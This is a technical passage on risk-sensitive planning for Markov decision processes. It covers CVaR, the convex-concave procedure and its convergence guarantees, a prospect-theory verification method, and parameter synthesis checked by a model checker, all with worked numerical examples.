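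Nested CVaR can err the other way. Suppose an improvement lowers the direct route's crash probability to 0.08, below the charger route's 0.088. The direct route's CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes is then 0.8. On the charger route, the nested value from the charger onwards is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. At the junction, the worst tenth consists of the 5% of immediate crashes and another 5% with a value of 0.4, which gives (0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4)/0.1 = 0.7. Nested CVaR therefore chooses the charger route, while static CVaR, which is 0.88 for that route, chooses the direct one. Modelling the same journey as one step instead of two can reverse the result without changing the probability of a crash.

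## The convex-concave procedure and what it guarantees

After choosing a risk measure, a planner still has to find a policy that does well by it. When the objective is a probability or an average, the search can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. The value of a random mix of two policies is linear in the mixing probability, so mixing a little of a better policy into a worse one always improves it. Many risk-sensitive objectives lack this property.

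Suppose a robot has two routes with certain costs of 10 and 20, and the planner minimises the mean plus 0.2 times the variance. If the robot takes the expensive route with probability λ, the mean is 10 + 10λ and the variance is 100λ(1 − λ), so the objective is

10 + 30λ − 20λ².

The objective equals 10 at λ = 0 and 20 at λ = 1, but it rises to 21.25 at λ = 0.75. A robot that always takes the expensive route does worse if it occasionally takes the cheap one, because the extra variance outweighs the saving. Always taking the expensive route is therefore a local minimum, even though always taking the cheap one would halve the objective. A plot shows this when there is one variable, but a policy for a large MDP has thousands, and the number of such local minima can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

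### Difference-of-convex programs

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, and solvers can find it efficiently. The robot's objective is not convex, but it is one convex function, 10 + 30λ, minus another, 20λ². A difference-of-convex (DC) program has this structure throughout:

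minimise f₀(x) − g₀(x)
subject to fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m,

where all the fᵢ and gᵢ are convex. For a policy problem, x could list the probability of each action in each state.

*The Concave-Convex Procedure* (Yuille and Rangarajan, 2003) shows that any function with bounded second derivatives can be written as a difference of two convex functions. Adding a large enough multiple of a strongly convex function makes the sum convex, and subtracting the same multiple recovers the original function. Any larger multiple also works, so the decomposition is never unique.

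This class includes very hard problems. Lipp and Boyd (2015), in *Variations and extension of the convex–concave procedure*, point out that the two constraints x² − x ≤ 0 and x − x² ≤ 0 together force x to be 0 or 1. DC programs can therefore express the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The DC form confines the difficulty to the subtracted functions gᵢ, and a tangent to each gᵢ bounds it everywhere.

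In some temporal logic problems, the formula's structure determines which parts need approximation. *STLCCP* (Takayama, Hashimoto and Ohtsuka, 2025) plans trajectories for deterministic systems against signal temporal logic, whose basic statements are inequalities about real-valued signals. It assigns each formula a number that is at most 0 exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula. This number is the maximum over the parts for "and" and "always", and the minimum for "or" and "eventually". If the inequalities are linear, the maximum is convex but the minimum generally is not, so only the disjunctive parts, such as "pass the obstacle on the left or on the right", need approximation.

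### The algorithm and its descent proof

The convex-concave procedure (CCP) starts from a feasible point x₀, which means one that satisfies all the constraints, and repeats three steps:

1. Replace each gᵢ with its tangent at the current point, ĝᵢ(x; xₖ) = gᵢ(xₖ) + ∇gᵢ(xₖ)ᵀ(x − xₖ).
2. Minimise f₀(x) − ĝ₀(x; xₖ) subject to fᵢ(x) − ĝᵢ(x; xₖ) ≤ 0. This problem is convex. Call its solution xₖ₊₁.
3. Stop if the objective has improved by less than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

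Yuille and Rangarajan introduced the procedure under this name for problems with at most linear constraints, and other researchers later extended it to difference-of-convex (DC) constraints. A closely related method, the DC algorithm (DCA), dates from the 1980s.

The tangent of a convex function never lies above the function, so ĝᵢ(x; xₖ) ≤ gᵢ(x) for every x, with equality at xₖ. Two guarantees follow from this fact alone.

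Every iterate is feasible. If xₖ is feasible, it also satisfies the constraints of the convex problem, because the tangents are exact there. The convex problem therefore has at least one feasible point, and its solution satisfies

fᵢ(xₖ₊₁) − gᵢ(xₖ₊₁) ≤ fᵢ(xₖ₊₁) − ĝᵢ(xₖ₊₁; xₖ) ≤ 0.

The objective never gets worse. Since xₖ₊₁ minimises the convex objective and xₖ was one of the candidates,

f₀(xₖ₊₁) − g₀(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f₀(xₖ₊₁) − ĝ₀(xₖ₊₁; xₖ) ≤ f₀(xₖ) − ĝ₀(xₖ; xₖ) = f₀(xₖ) − g₀(xₖ).

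The proof holds for steps of any length because the bounds hold everywhere. Sequential quadratic programming, a common alternative, approximates the objective by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones, and often has to restrict each step to a region where these approximations are accurate. CCP also works with an imprecise solver, because the proof requires only a point that satisfies the convex constraints and is at least as good as xₖ in the convex problem. A user can therefore stop at any time and keep the current policy.

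### Where the procedure ends up

Lipp and Boyd use the problem of minimising x⁴ − x² to show the limits of these guarantees. Its minimum is −0.25, at x = ±1/√2 ≈ ±0.707. With f₀ = x⁴ and g₀ = x², the convex problem at xₖ is to minimise x⁴ − 2xₖx plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4x³ = 2xₖ, so

xₖ₊₁ = (xₖ/2)^(1/3).

From x = 1, the next points are 0.794, 0.735 and 0.716, converging to 0.707. The objective falls from 0 to −0.233, −0.248 and then −0.2498. At x = 0, the tangent of x² is horizontal, so the convex problem is to minimise x⁴, and its solution is again 0. A procedure that starts at 0 therefore stays there, although 0 is a local maximum.

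A tiny displacement from 0 is enough to escape it. From x = 0.001, the iterates are 0.079, 0.341 and 0.555, and they also tend to 0.707. But the descent proof still holds for the start at 0, where the objective stays constant, because it guarantees only that the objective does not get worse.

The example contradicts a claim that often appears in applications. In *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures*, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2018) use the procedure for prospect-theory objectives and write that it will converge to a local optimum. In general, the procedure does not guarantee this. The policies it returns are still valid, but their local optimality needs a separate proof.

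In *On the Convergence of the Concave-Convex Procedure*, Sriperumbudur and Lanckriet (2009) considered Yuille and Rangarajan's original convergence argument incomplete, because a falling objective does not by itself show where the iterates end up. Their theorem for DC constraints assumes that the functions are differentiable, the iterates stay in a bounded set, every convex problem has a solution, and the constraints satisfy a regularity condition called a constraint qualification. Under these assumptions, every limit point of the iterates is stationary, meaning that it satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Roughly, this means that no feasible direction improves the objective to first order. Local minima meet these conditions, but so do saddle points and some local maxima.

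Researchers call this result "global convergence", a term that Sriperumbudur and Lanckriet describe as a misnomer. The result holds from every starting point, but it does not guarantee a global optimum. Unless the functions are strictly convex, the iterates may not even converge to a single point, because they can alternate between two solutions with the same value.

The regularity condition can fail when the planner requires a deterministic policy by imposing the constraints x² − x ≤ 0 and x − x² ≤ 0 on each action probability x. At xₖ = 0, the tangent of x² is 0, so the second constraint becomes x ≤ 0. At xₖ = 1, the tangent is 2x − 1, so it becomes x ≥ 1. In both cases, the current point is the only feasible point of the convex problem. The procedure therefore returns the deterministic policy it started from, whatever the objective. The 2021 paper *DC Semidefinite Programming and Cone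 Constrained DC Optimization* excludes such cases with Slater's condition, which requires the convex problem at the limit point to have a strictly feasible point.

### Convergence results from 2025 and 2026

Newer results give convergence rates and stronger kinds of stationary point. Gratton and Toint (2026), in *Iteration complexity of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm for unconstrained optimization*, prove that the number of iterations the algorithm (DCA) needs to bring the gradient below ε grows more slowly than 1/ε², but can come arbitrarily close to that rate. Steepest descent, which ignores the DC structure, has a worst-case rate of the same order, though they note that DCA may be much faster in practice. Their slow example is a convex function, which a good convex solver would minimise faster. For non-convex constraints, *Complexity Analysis of Convex Majorization Schemes for Nonconvex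 Constrained Optimization* (2025) bounds the number of iterations from a strictly feasible start to an approximate KKT point.

For functions with kinks, the procedure guarantees only a critical point, where the two convex parts share a subgradient (the slope of a line that touches the function from below). For example, x² − |x| has its minimum of −0.25 at ±0.5. At 0, the subgradients of |x| are all the numbers from −1 to 1, and the slope of x² is 0, so 0 is critical even though the objective falls in both directions from there. Starting at 0, the solver stays there if it uses the subgradient 0 for |x|, but moves straight to 0.5 if it uses 1.

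Feng and Yuan (2026) avoid this in *A Perturbed DCA for Computing d-Stationary Points of Nonsmooth DC Programs* by taking the tangent at a random point near the current one. Next to 0, the slope of |x| is either −1 or 1, so the method always moves to one of the two minima. Under their assumptions, a variant of the method reaches, with probability 1, directional-stationary points, from which the objective doesn't fall to first order in any direction. When the subtracted function consists of finitely many linear pieces, every such point is a local minimum, so the common claim is true in this case. It remains false for x⁴ − x², where 0 is directional-stationary because the slope there is zero in both directions.

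*Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step* (2026) obtains a similar guarantee by adding one random trial step per iteration, and it keeps DCA's convergence rate. *Multi-period Value-at-Risk Constrained Portfolio Optimization via DC Programming* (2026) proves, for a portfolio problem with a limit on value-at-risk, that the objective decreases and that limit points are critical. None of these results bounds the distance to the global optimum.

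### Starting points, slack variables and software

The result depends on where the procedure starts. In the robot's problem, replacing 20λ² with its tangent at λₖ makes the objective a straight line with slope 30 − 40λₖ. At λₖ = 0.7 the slope is positive, so the procedure jumps to λ = 0, the cheap route. At λₖ = 0.8 the slope is negative, so it jumps to λ = 1, the expensive route.

The usual remedy is to run the procedure from several starting points and keep the best result. Lipp and Boyd packed 41 equal circles into a square from 1,000 random starts. About 14% of the runs came within 1% of the best known packing, and the best run covered 79.272% of the square, compared with the record of 79.273%. A new policy problem usually has no such record to compare results against.

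The basic procedure also needs a feasible start. Any policy will do if the only constraints are that the action probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. If the specification also limits risk, the starting policy must meet that limit, and finding one may be the very problem the procedure was meant to solve. Lipp and Boyd's penalty version allows violations at first. It relaxes each constraint to fᵢ(x) − ĝᵢ(x; xₖ) ≤ sᵢ, with a slack variable sᵢ ≥ 0, and adds τₖ · Σ sᵢ to the objective. The penalty weight τₖ grows by a fixed factor at each iteration until it reaches a maximum. The objective can now rise between iterations, and the procedure may converge to a point that still violates the constraints. Lipp and Boyd nevertheless suggest this version even when a feasible start is available, because a temporary violation can lead to a better region.

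*Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (Shen, Diamond and colleagues, 2016) presents DCCP, a Python package that automates the method. The user builds the objective and constraints from a library of functions known to be convex or concave. The package uses composition rules to determine the curvature of each expression, takes tangents where necessary and runs the penalty version.

DCCP also handles functions that are not defined everywhere. For example, to minimise √x, the plain method follows the tangent to a negative x, where √x is undefined. Restricting x to non-negative values leads to x = 0, where the slope is infinite and there is no usable tangent. DCCP therefore moves only part of the way, approaching 0 without reaching it. The probability weighting functions of prospect theory also have an infinite slope at 0. The package reports the largest slack at each iteration. Users need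 to check this value, because a run that ends normally with positive slack has not found a feasible point.

### A witness and a failed search

To prove a specification such as "some policy has risk at most 15", the procedure only has to find one policy that meets the limit. This policy, called a witness, can be a local minimum, a saddle point or an arbitrary guess, because anyone can fix it, compute its risk in the induced Markov chain and compare the result with the limit. The check should use the original risk measure if the optimisation used an approximation, and it should leave a margin for rounding errors.

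A failed search does not show whether such a policy exists. With a limit of 15, the robot's planner fails when it starts from λ = 0.8. The procedure ends at a value of 20, even though a route with a value of 10 would meet the limit. Lipp and Boyd measured such failures on random satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. An integer programming solver had confirmed that every problem had a solution. With ten random starts per problem, the procedure found solutions consistently up to about 3.5 conditions per variable, and less often beyond that. Failed runs typically met almost all the conditions, so nearly meeting them is not evidence that a solution is nearby or that none exists.

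If a specification applies to every policy, such as "no policy has risk above 15", one policy with a higher risk refutes it, but a CCP search that finds none does not confirm it. CCP can therefore prove that a suitable policy exists and find counterexamples, but proving that no suitable policy exists, or that all policies are safe, requires a bound on the global optimum.

Branch and bound divides the range of the variables into boxes and computes a lower bound on the objective in each. It discards every box whose lower bound is above the best value found so far. For x⁴ − x² on the interval from a to b, the straight line joining the endpoints of −x² lies below the curve, so the minimum of x⁴ − (a + b)x + ab on that interval is a lower bound.

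On the interval from 0 to 1, this bound is −0.472, attained at x ≈ 0.630, where the true objective is −0.239. Splitting the interval in half gives a lower bound of −0.188 on the left, so that half cannot contain the minimum. The right half has a lower bound of −0.311 and yields a point with value −0.2496. After one more split, the minimum provably lies between −0.262 and −0.2496. If a specification required a value of at most −0.3, the lower bound of −0.262 would prove that no point in the interval meets it. CCP could not prove this, however many times it was run.

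The computation needed for this certainty can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of 20 variables just once produces about a million boxes. The method is practical only if it can discard most of them early, and Lipp and Boyd report that global methods are often slow.

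## The 2018 method for prospect-theory objectives

In 2013, Lin showed that dynamic programming works for nested cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which applies the measure again at every step. His equation requires solving a non-linear optimisation problem for each state and time step. In 2018, Cubuktepe and Topcu proposed approximating each of these problems by a difference-of-convex (DC) program and solving it with the convex-concave procedure (CCP). They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet considered formal quantitative verification with risk-sensitive measures. Quantile queries for MDPs, which Brihaye and colleagues cite, are older, but they do not involve prospect theory.

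### Backward induction in layers

The method covers reachability within a fixed number of steps T. Taking the product of the MDP with an automaton reduces many temporal logic specifications to this problem. At time T, a state has value 1 if it belongs to the target set and 0 otherwise. The planner then works backwards from time T − 1, choosing the action probabilities that give the highest value for each state at each time. The resulting policy may randomise and may depend on the time as well as the state.

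In the risk-neutral case, the value of a choice is the average value of the next states. CPT cannot just replace each probability in this average with its weight, because the weight of two outcomes together generally differs from the sum of their separate weights. It needs the probability of doing at least this well. Cubuktepe and Topcu therefore sort the next states by value, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₙ, set p₀ = 0, and rewrite the average as

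Σ_q (p_q − p_(q−1)) · Φ_q,

where Φ_q is the probability of moving to a state with value at least p_q. This is the same area measured differently. The usual average adds up one column per next state, with the probability as its width and the value as its height, while the new sum cuts the area into horizontal layers. With a utility function u and a weighting function w, the CPT value is

Σ_q (u(p_q) − u(p_(q−1))) · w(Φ_q).

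Because the planner works backwards, it has already computed the values p_q when it chooses the action probabilities. It can sort them in advance and treat the utility differences as non-negative constants. Each Φ_q is linear in the action probabilities, so w is the only remaining non-linear part.

Cubuktepe and Topcu illustrate this with a model of four states. From the current state, action a leads with certainty to a state with value 0.5. Action b leads to a state with value 0.9 with probability 0.4, and to one with value 0.2 with probability 0.6. If the planner chooses b with probability λ, the chance of a value of at least 0.2 is 1, the chance of at least 0.5 is 1 − 0.6λ, and the chance of 0.9 is 0.4λ. The average is therefore

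0.2 · 1 + 0.3 · (1 − 0.6λ) + 0.4 · 0.4λ = 0.5 − 0.02λ.

A risk-neutral planner always chooses a, which succeeds with probability 0.50, compared with 0.48 for b.

### Why polynomials fail near zero

For most of their experiments, Cubuktepe and Topcu use the utility function u(x) = x^0.88 and the weighting function

w(k) = exp(−0.5 · (−ln k)^0.9),

a form that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998. Before CCP can use w, someone has to write it as a difference of convex functions that a solver accepts. A polynomial is an obvious candidate, since each of its terms is convex or concave for positive k. Cubuktepe and Topcu tried a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 25 with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and its curve visibly departed from the weighting function.

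The difficulty comes from how steeply w rises near zero. A probability of 0.0001 has a weight of about 0.025, which is 250 times as large, and this ratio grows without limit as k approaches 0, so w has no Lipschitz constant (a finite bound on its slope). Every polynomial has a finite slope at 0, so it can follow the initial rise only if its degree is very high. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on [0, 1] as closely as desired, but for a function like w the error falls slowly as the degree increases. For k^0.4, for example, the smallest possible error of a polynomial of degree n shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−0.8), so reducing the error tenfold takes a degree about 18 times as high.

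Cubuktepe and Topcu solve this by allowing fractional powers, which also have an infinite slope at 0. Their approximation f is a posynomial, a sum of powers of k with positive coefficients. It has seven terms:

| Power of k | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.00231 | 0.00128 | 0.19578 | 0.59897 | 0.15968 | 0.03318 | 0.00847 |

For probabilities between 0.0001 and 1, f differs from w by less than about 0.0004. The relative error is larger for very rare events. At a probability of one in ten million, f is about 0.0029 and w about 0.0022, so f is 31% too high. Small errors can also build up over time, because the coefficients add up to 0.99967 instead of 1. With linear utility, a sure success that takes 100 steps would have a value of about 0.968.

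A short sum also reduces computing time, because the solver represents powers with extra variables and matrix inequalities. For example, when y is positive, the constraint y³ ≤ x becomes y² ≤ z and z² ≤ xy, where z is an additional variable. A dense polynomial of high degree would need many more of these constraints than a sum of seven terms.

### Solving the four-state example

A power k^a is concave if a is between 0 and 1, and convex if a is at least 1. In the posynomial, only the terms with exponents 3 and 23 are convex. Their coefficients sum to about 0.042, or 4% of the total. Multiplying by the non-negative utility differences and substituting the linear expressions Φ_q does not change which terms are convex. In a maximisation, CCP therefore replaces only these two terms with tangents and keeps the other five exactly. The two convex terms matter mainly near k = 1, where they contribute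 about 39% of the slope.

Cubuktepe and Topcu write out the optimisation problem for the four-state example but print no solution. With their weighting and utility functions, the objective is approximately

0.2426 + 0.3008 · w(1 − 0.6λ) + 0.3681 · w(0.4λ).

The CPT value is 0.543 for a and 0.664 for b, so the planner ranks b higher even though b has the lower probability of success. A mixture of the two can have a higher CPT value than either action alone. Starting from "always a", CCP with the posynomial moves to λ ≈ 0.48, then 0.76, and settles at 0.80. At λ = 0.8, the CPT value is 0.666 and the true probability of success is 0.484.

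| Policy | True probability | CPT value, 2018 weighting | CPT value, Tversky and Kahneman's weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.500 | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| Always b | 0.480 | 0.664 | 0.490 |
| b with probability 0.8 | 0.484 | 0.666 | 0.493 |

The objective has only one peak, so the local optimum is also global here. The weighting function causes the preference for b, because with the same utility but undistorted probabilities, a has a value of 0.543 and b has 0.510. The last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for gains, and a again has the highest value.

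Minimisation is harder because CCP now keeps the powers 3 and 23 and replaces the five concave powers, which carry 96% of the weight, with tangents. Suppose the values in the example are probabilities of a crash, and the planner wants the smallest CPT value. Both "always a" and "always b" are local minima, with values of 0.543 and 0.664. From λ = 0.9, CCP moves to b and stops, although a has a lower value. Starting at "always a" is also a problem, because 0.4λ is then 0 and the concave powers have no finite slope there. CCP would have to start from a policy that mixes the two actions.

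### Costs and rewards

Reachability has no costs before the end, so the utility function applies only to known values of next states. If an action has an immediate cost that the planner can influence, this cost depends on the action probabilities and also enters the utility function. The resulting utility is then multiplied by the weighted probability of reaching the next states. Cubuktepe and Topcu know of no general method for such objectives, but they identify two special cases that their method can handle.

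When the cost depends only on the current state, it is a constant C(s), and the utility differences become u(C(s) + v_q) − u(C(s) + v_(q−1)), where v_q is the value of the next state. These differences are still known in advance, so the problem remains a DC program. This case covers a robot whose cost is 1 for each move plus a penalty on obstacle cells.

The other case allows costs that depend on the action but requires linear utility. The immediate cost or reward then separates from the future value, and Cubuktepe and Topcu add it to the objective as

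γ = Σ_a f(σ(a)) · R(a),

where σ(a) is the probability of action a and R(a) its reward. As printed, this formula weights each action's probability separately, although CPT requires cumulative weighting. Suppose two actions both have a reward of 1. Choosing either with certainty gives about 1, but tossing a fair coin between them gives 2 · f(0.5) ≈ 1.40. A planner that maximises this objective has a reason to randomise even if the actions are identical.

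### Optimism about gains and pessimism about costs

CPT's weighting functions usually inflate only small probabilities, but the one in these experiments inflates almost every probability. The weight w(k) equals k where 0.5 · (−ln k)^0.9 = −ln k, which gives −ln k = 0.5¹⁰ and k ≈ 0.9990. Below this point, w(k) is greater than k.

| True probability | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 weighting | 0.139 | 0.347 | 0.698 | 0.936 |
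| Tversky and Kahneman, gains | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 |

The parameters 0.5 and 0.9 also appear in Lin's example about people choosing between a job and founding a company. Lin introduces them "for the purpose of this example" and does not estimate them from data.

A weighting function of this kind makes the planner optimistic when the specification is about gains, because it inflates the probability of doing well, and pessimistic when the specification is about costs, because it inflates the probability of doing badly. For example, it gives a 5% chance of a crash a weight of about 26%. The policy can therefore depend on whether the engineer asks for a high probability of success or a low probability of failure.

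The four-state example shows this even with linear utility. If the planner maximises success, the value of b is 0.2 + 0.7 · w(0.4) ≈ 0.641, so b beats a, which has a value of 0.5. If the planner instead minimises failure, the possible failure probabilities after b are 0.1 and 0.8. The value of b is then 0.1 + 0.7 · w(0.6) ≈ 0.633, so a is better because its value is still only 0.5. With ordinary probabilities, the two objectives are equivalent because success and failure add up to 1, but here b has a value above 0.6 for both.

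### The effect of many steps

Because the measure is nested, the distortion also depends on how many random steps lead to the goal. Suppose a robot must succeed at three steps in a row, each with probability 0.5. With linear utility, the nested value is w(0.5)³, while the static value is w(0.125).

| Weighting function | True probability | Nested value | Static value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method | 0.125 | 0.340 | 0.380 |
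| Tversky and Kahneman, gains | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.208 |

With the 2018 weighting, the nested and static values are both far above the true probability. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting, the nested value is below it and the static value is above it. A user therefore needs to know the parameters, the form of nesting and the number of steps before drawing conclusions about the true probability.

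The utility function x^0.88 also distorts the result. The printed formula applies it to the value of the next state at every step. If a step leads with certainty to a state with value p, the value before that step is p^0.88, which is higher than p. Ten such steps raise a value of 0.01 to about 0.277. Modeling one certain move as several would therefore raise a policy's value.

This utility function also falls outside Lin's theorem, which assumes that doubling every reward doubles the value. With x^0.88, doubling the rewards multiplies the value by only about 1.84. Backward induction still finds the best nested value for a finite horizon, because the induction step in Lin's proof relies on monotonicity. But the power utility makes this value even harder to interpret.

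### Experiments

Cubuktepe and Topcu tested the method on a grid world, a consensus protocol and a model of ride-sharing passengers. They used an ordinary laptop processor, 8 GB of memory and the commercial solver MOSEK.

The 50 × 50 grid world has obstacles in 300 cells. The agent has up to 100 steps to reach its destination, with a cost of 1 per move and 50 for hitting an obstacle. In the paper, a move leads to the intended cell with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a random neighbouring cell, but these two probabilities may have been switched by mistake. Cubuktepe and Topcu simulated each of the two policies 500 times.

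| Policy | Runs with a crash | Crash rate, with 95% interval | Mean cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 41 | 8.2% (6.1% to 10.9%) | 38.1 |
| CPT | 6 | 1.2% (0.6% to 2.6%) | 57.6 |

The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the simulation. They cover only sampling error and assume that the model is correct. Simulation was unnecessary for a problem of this size, since a model checker can compute each policy's crash probability directly.

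The CPT policy had about 0.07 fewer crashes per run but needed about 19.5 more moves per successful run, or roughly 280 extra moves for each crash avoided. This figure is approximate because the mean costs exclude runs with crashes. The model's crash penalty is only 50, so an ordinary planner with a penalty of several hundred might have chosen a similarly cautious route. Cubuktepe and Topcu do not compare their policy with such a planner, or with one that directly limits the crash probability. The experiment therefore shows that the method can produce a cautious policy, but not that prospect theory was necessary to find it.

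The consensus protocol comes from a standard set of model-checking benchmarks. Several processes use a shared random walk to agree on a coin value, and a parameter K determines how far the walk must go. One property is the maximum probability that the protocol finishes without all coins having the same value.

| K | States | Time | True probability | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 272 | 42 s | 0.108 | 0.315 |
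| 16 | 2,064 | 472 s | 0.016 | 0.212 |

Raising K from 2 to 16 reduces the true probability of disagreement by about 85% but the CPT value by only a third. At K = 16, the CPT value is about 13 times the true probability. An engineer who read the CPT value as a failure rate would badly underestimate how much the longer protocol helps.

These values are also surprisingly low for the printed formula. If the power utility were applied at every step, the values in a long random walk should approach 1, so the software may have treated the utility differently.

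For K = 64, the model has 8,208 states, and the computation took 2,954 seconds. That is 30 times as many states and 71 times as long as for K = 2. Cubuktepe and Topcu acknowledge that their method is slower than computing expected values, and attribute this to the matrix inequalities that represent the powers.

They also compute the minimum probability that the protocol finishes with every coin showing 1. The true minimum is 0.383 for K = 2, 0.484 for K = 16 and 0.498 for K = 64. CCP has to minimise the corresponding CPT values, and it can stop at a poor local minimum, as it does in the four-state example. The value it returns is that of one particular policy, and other policies may have lower values.

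The ride-sharing model instead describes how a passenger might behave. At each of five opportunities, the passenger sees a price multiplier between 1.0 and 2.2 and decides whether to take a ride or wait. The base prices come from Uber's service in Washington, DC. At the first opportunity, the modelled passenger takes a ride with probability 0.88 at the lowest price and 0.13 at the highest. At the last opportunity, the probability is at least 0.98 at every price.

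This pattern is plausible, but Cubuktepe and Topcu do not compare it with real passengers' choices. The model uses action-dependent rewards and linear utility, so some of the randomness in the passenger's choices may come from the separate weighting of action probabilities, which favours randomisation for its own sake.

### What the computed policy proves

When the method maximises a value, it returns a policy with a known nested CPT value under the posynomial weighting. This value is a lower bound on the best possible one. The policy can serve as a witness for a specification such as "some policy has a nested CPT value of at least 0.6" if its value, recalculated with the original weighting function, is at least 0.6.

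The method provides no upper bound on the best value. A poor local optimum at a late step lowers the values that the planner uses at every earlier step, so the total loss can exceed the loss in any single subproblem. Cubuktepe and Topcu leave a bound on the distance to the global optimum for future work. Brihaye and colleagues later developed an algorithm with such a bound, but for static CPT.

Even an exact nested CPT value would not determine the probability of success. With the 2018 weighting and linear utility, a value of 0.340 can correspond to a total success probability of about 0.095 over a single step, 0.125 over three successive steps, or about 0.244 over 100 equal steps.

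For a fixed policy under this weighting, a low CPT value for a crash implies a low true crash probability, because w(k) is greater than k for nearly every probability k. Above k = 0.999, w(k) falls below k, but by less than 0.0001 per step. The resulting limit is very strict, since the crash probability in a single step must be below about 0.0007 for its weight to be at most 0.05. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting, a low CPT value does not imply a low crash probability, because the nested value can be lower than the true probability.

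A high CPT value for success does not give a comparable assurance. In a single step, a CPT value of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.84, and over several steps the CPT value depends on how the model divides the run. If the requirement concerns safety, the engineer should hold the computed policy fixed and check its actual probability of success in the induced Markov chain. In the four-state example, this probability is 0.484 for the CPT-optimal policy. That policy would fail a requirement of at least 0.49, which the risk-neutral policy meets.

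## Convex-concave programming with a model checker in the loop, from 2018

*Synthesis in pMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) runs a model checker after every step of the convex-concave procedure (CCP) and continues the search from the checker's results. Checking only the finished policy can reveal that the optimiser made an error, but it doesn't help to correct it. The specifications are ordinary limits on a probability or an expected cost. The problem is non-convex because the designer still has to choose some of the model's transition probabilities.

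### Parameter synthesis

In a parametric MDP, the transition probabilities are functions of parameters, such as v and 1 − v for a parameter v. Parameter synthesis is the search for parameter values that make the MDP meet its specification.

One example is the Ethernet protocol. When two stations send at the same time, their packets collide, and each station waits for a random delay, drawn from a uniform distribution, before trying again. Short delays save time but make another collision more likely. Cubuktepe and colleagues treated the delay probabilities as 26 parameters and found a distribution with a lower expected sending time than the uniform one.

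The designer chooses only the parameters, so the specification must hold under every policy for the remaining actions. A model with no choice of actions is a parametric Markov chain.

The smallest example in the 2018 paper is such a chain. It moves from s₀ to s₁ with probability v, from s₁ to s₂ with probability 1 − v, and from s₂ to the target with probability v. Any other move ends in a state from which the target is unreachable, so the reachability probability is v²(1 − v). Suppose the target is a fault and the probability of reaching it must be at most 0.1. Both v = 0.4 and v = 0.9 meet this limit, with probabilities of 0.096 and 0.081, but v = 0.65, halfway between them, gives 0.148. The acceptable values form two intervals, one up to about 0.413 and the other from about 0.867 upward.

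In larger models, the formula for this probability can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The method avoids writing it out by extending the linear program for reachability, which has one variable p(s) per state:

minimise p(s₀)
subject to p(s) = 1 for target states,
p(s) ≥ Σ_s′ P_v(s, a, s′) · p(s′) for every other state s and action a,
p(s₀) ≤ L.

Here L is the limit in the specification. Further constraints make the transition probabilities add up to 1 and keep them above a small positive constant, so that the parameters cannot remove a transition from the model.

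In the ordinary linear program, the transition probabilities are known numbers, but here they depend on v, so the constraints contain products such as v · p(s′). If the transition probabilities are linear in the parameters, as in almost all published benchmarks, the program is a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP). A product yz is not convex. Along the line z = y it equals y² and curves upwards, but along z = −y it equals −y² and curves downwards.

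### Splitting a product into convex parts

Every product is a difference of two convex functions:

yz = ½(y + z)² − ½(y² + z²).

CCP keeps the first square and replaces ½(y² + z²) with its tangent at the current point (ŷ, ẑ). The result exceeds yz by ½(y − ŷ)² + ½(z − ẑ)², so it is accurate near the current point and too high elsewhere. For a product with a negative coefficient, the same method works with (y − z)².

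In the chain, let the search start at v = 0.5, where the exact values are p(s₂) = 0.5, p(s₁) = 0.25 and p(s₀) = 0.125. In the convex problem, the smallest possible p(s₂) is v. The smallest possible p(s₁) is v(1 − v) + (v − 0.5)², which equals 0.25 for every v. The smallest possible p(s₀) is therefore

0.25v + ½(v − 0.5)²,

which has its minimum of about 0.094 at v = 0.25. The true probability at v = 0.25 is only 0.047.

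If the limit is 0.1, the optimiser itself can confirm that v = 0.25 is acceptable. If the limit is 0.08, the convex problem has no solution without slack variables. With them, its solution is still v = 0.25 but has a positive violation, so plain CCP would continue even though it had already found a good value.

### Adding the model checker

The 2018 method, which Cubuktepe and colleagues built into the tool PROPhESY, repeats three steps:

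1. Solve the convex problem around the current parameters and state values.
2. Insert the new parameters into the model, and compute its actual probabilities with the model checker Storm.
3. Stop if these probabilities meet the specification. Otherwise, use them as the state values for the next convex problem.

With a limit of 0.08, the search in the example stops after one round. The exact values also improve later rounds. Small violations of many constraints can add up to a large error in the probability, so CCP can settle at a point where the total violation is small but the true probability is far from the limit. Replacing the optimiser's state values with the checker's removes this inconsistency.

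The main advantage is that the method accepts parameters only after the model checker has verified them. Rounding errors in the optimiser, a poor local optimum or badly chosen settings can slow the search or make it fail, but they cannot make unsuitable parameters pass a correct check. Model checkers can also use exact arithmetic, which removes rounding errors from the check itself. On a model with 44 states and 26 parameters, a general package for QCQPs ran for 54 seconds and returned a solution that violated the specification. The combined method solved the same problem in less than a second.

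The checker's effect on speed varies by problem. Without its results, CCP exceeded the 30-minute limit even on an easy maze problem that the combined method solved within about a minute. A network scheduling problem took about five times as long without them, but they saved little time on a protocol for exchanging messages.

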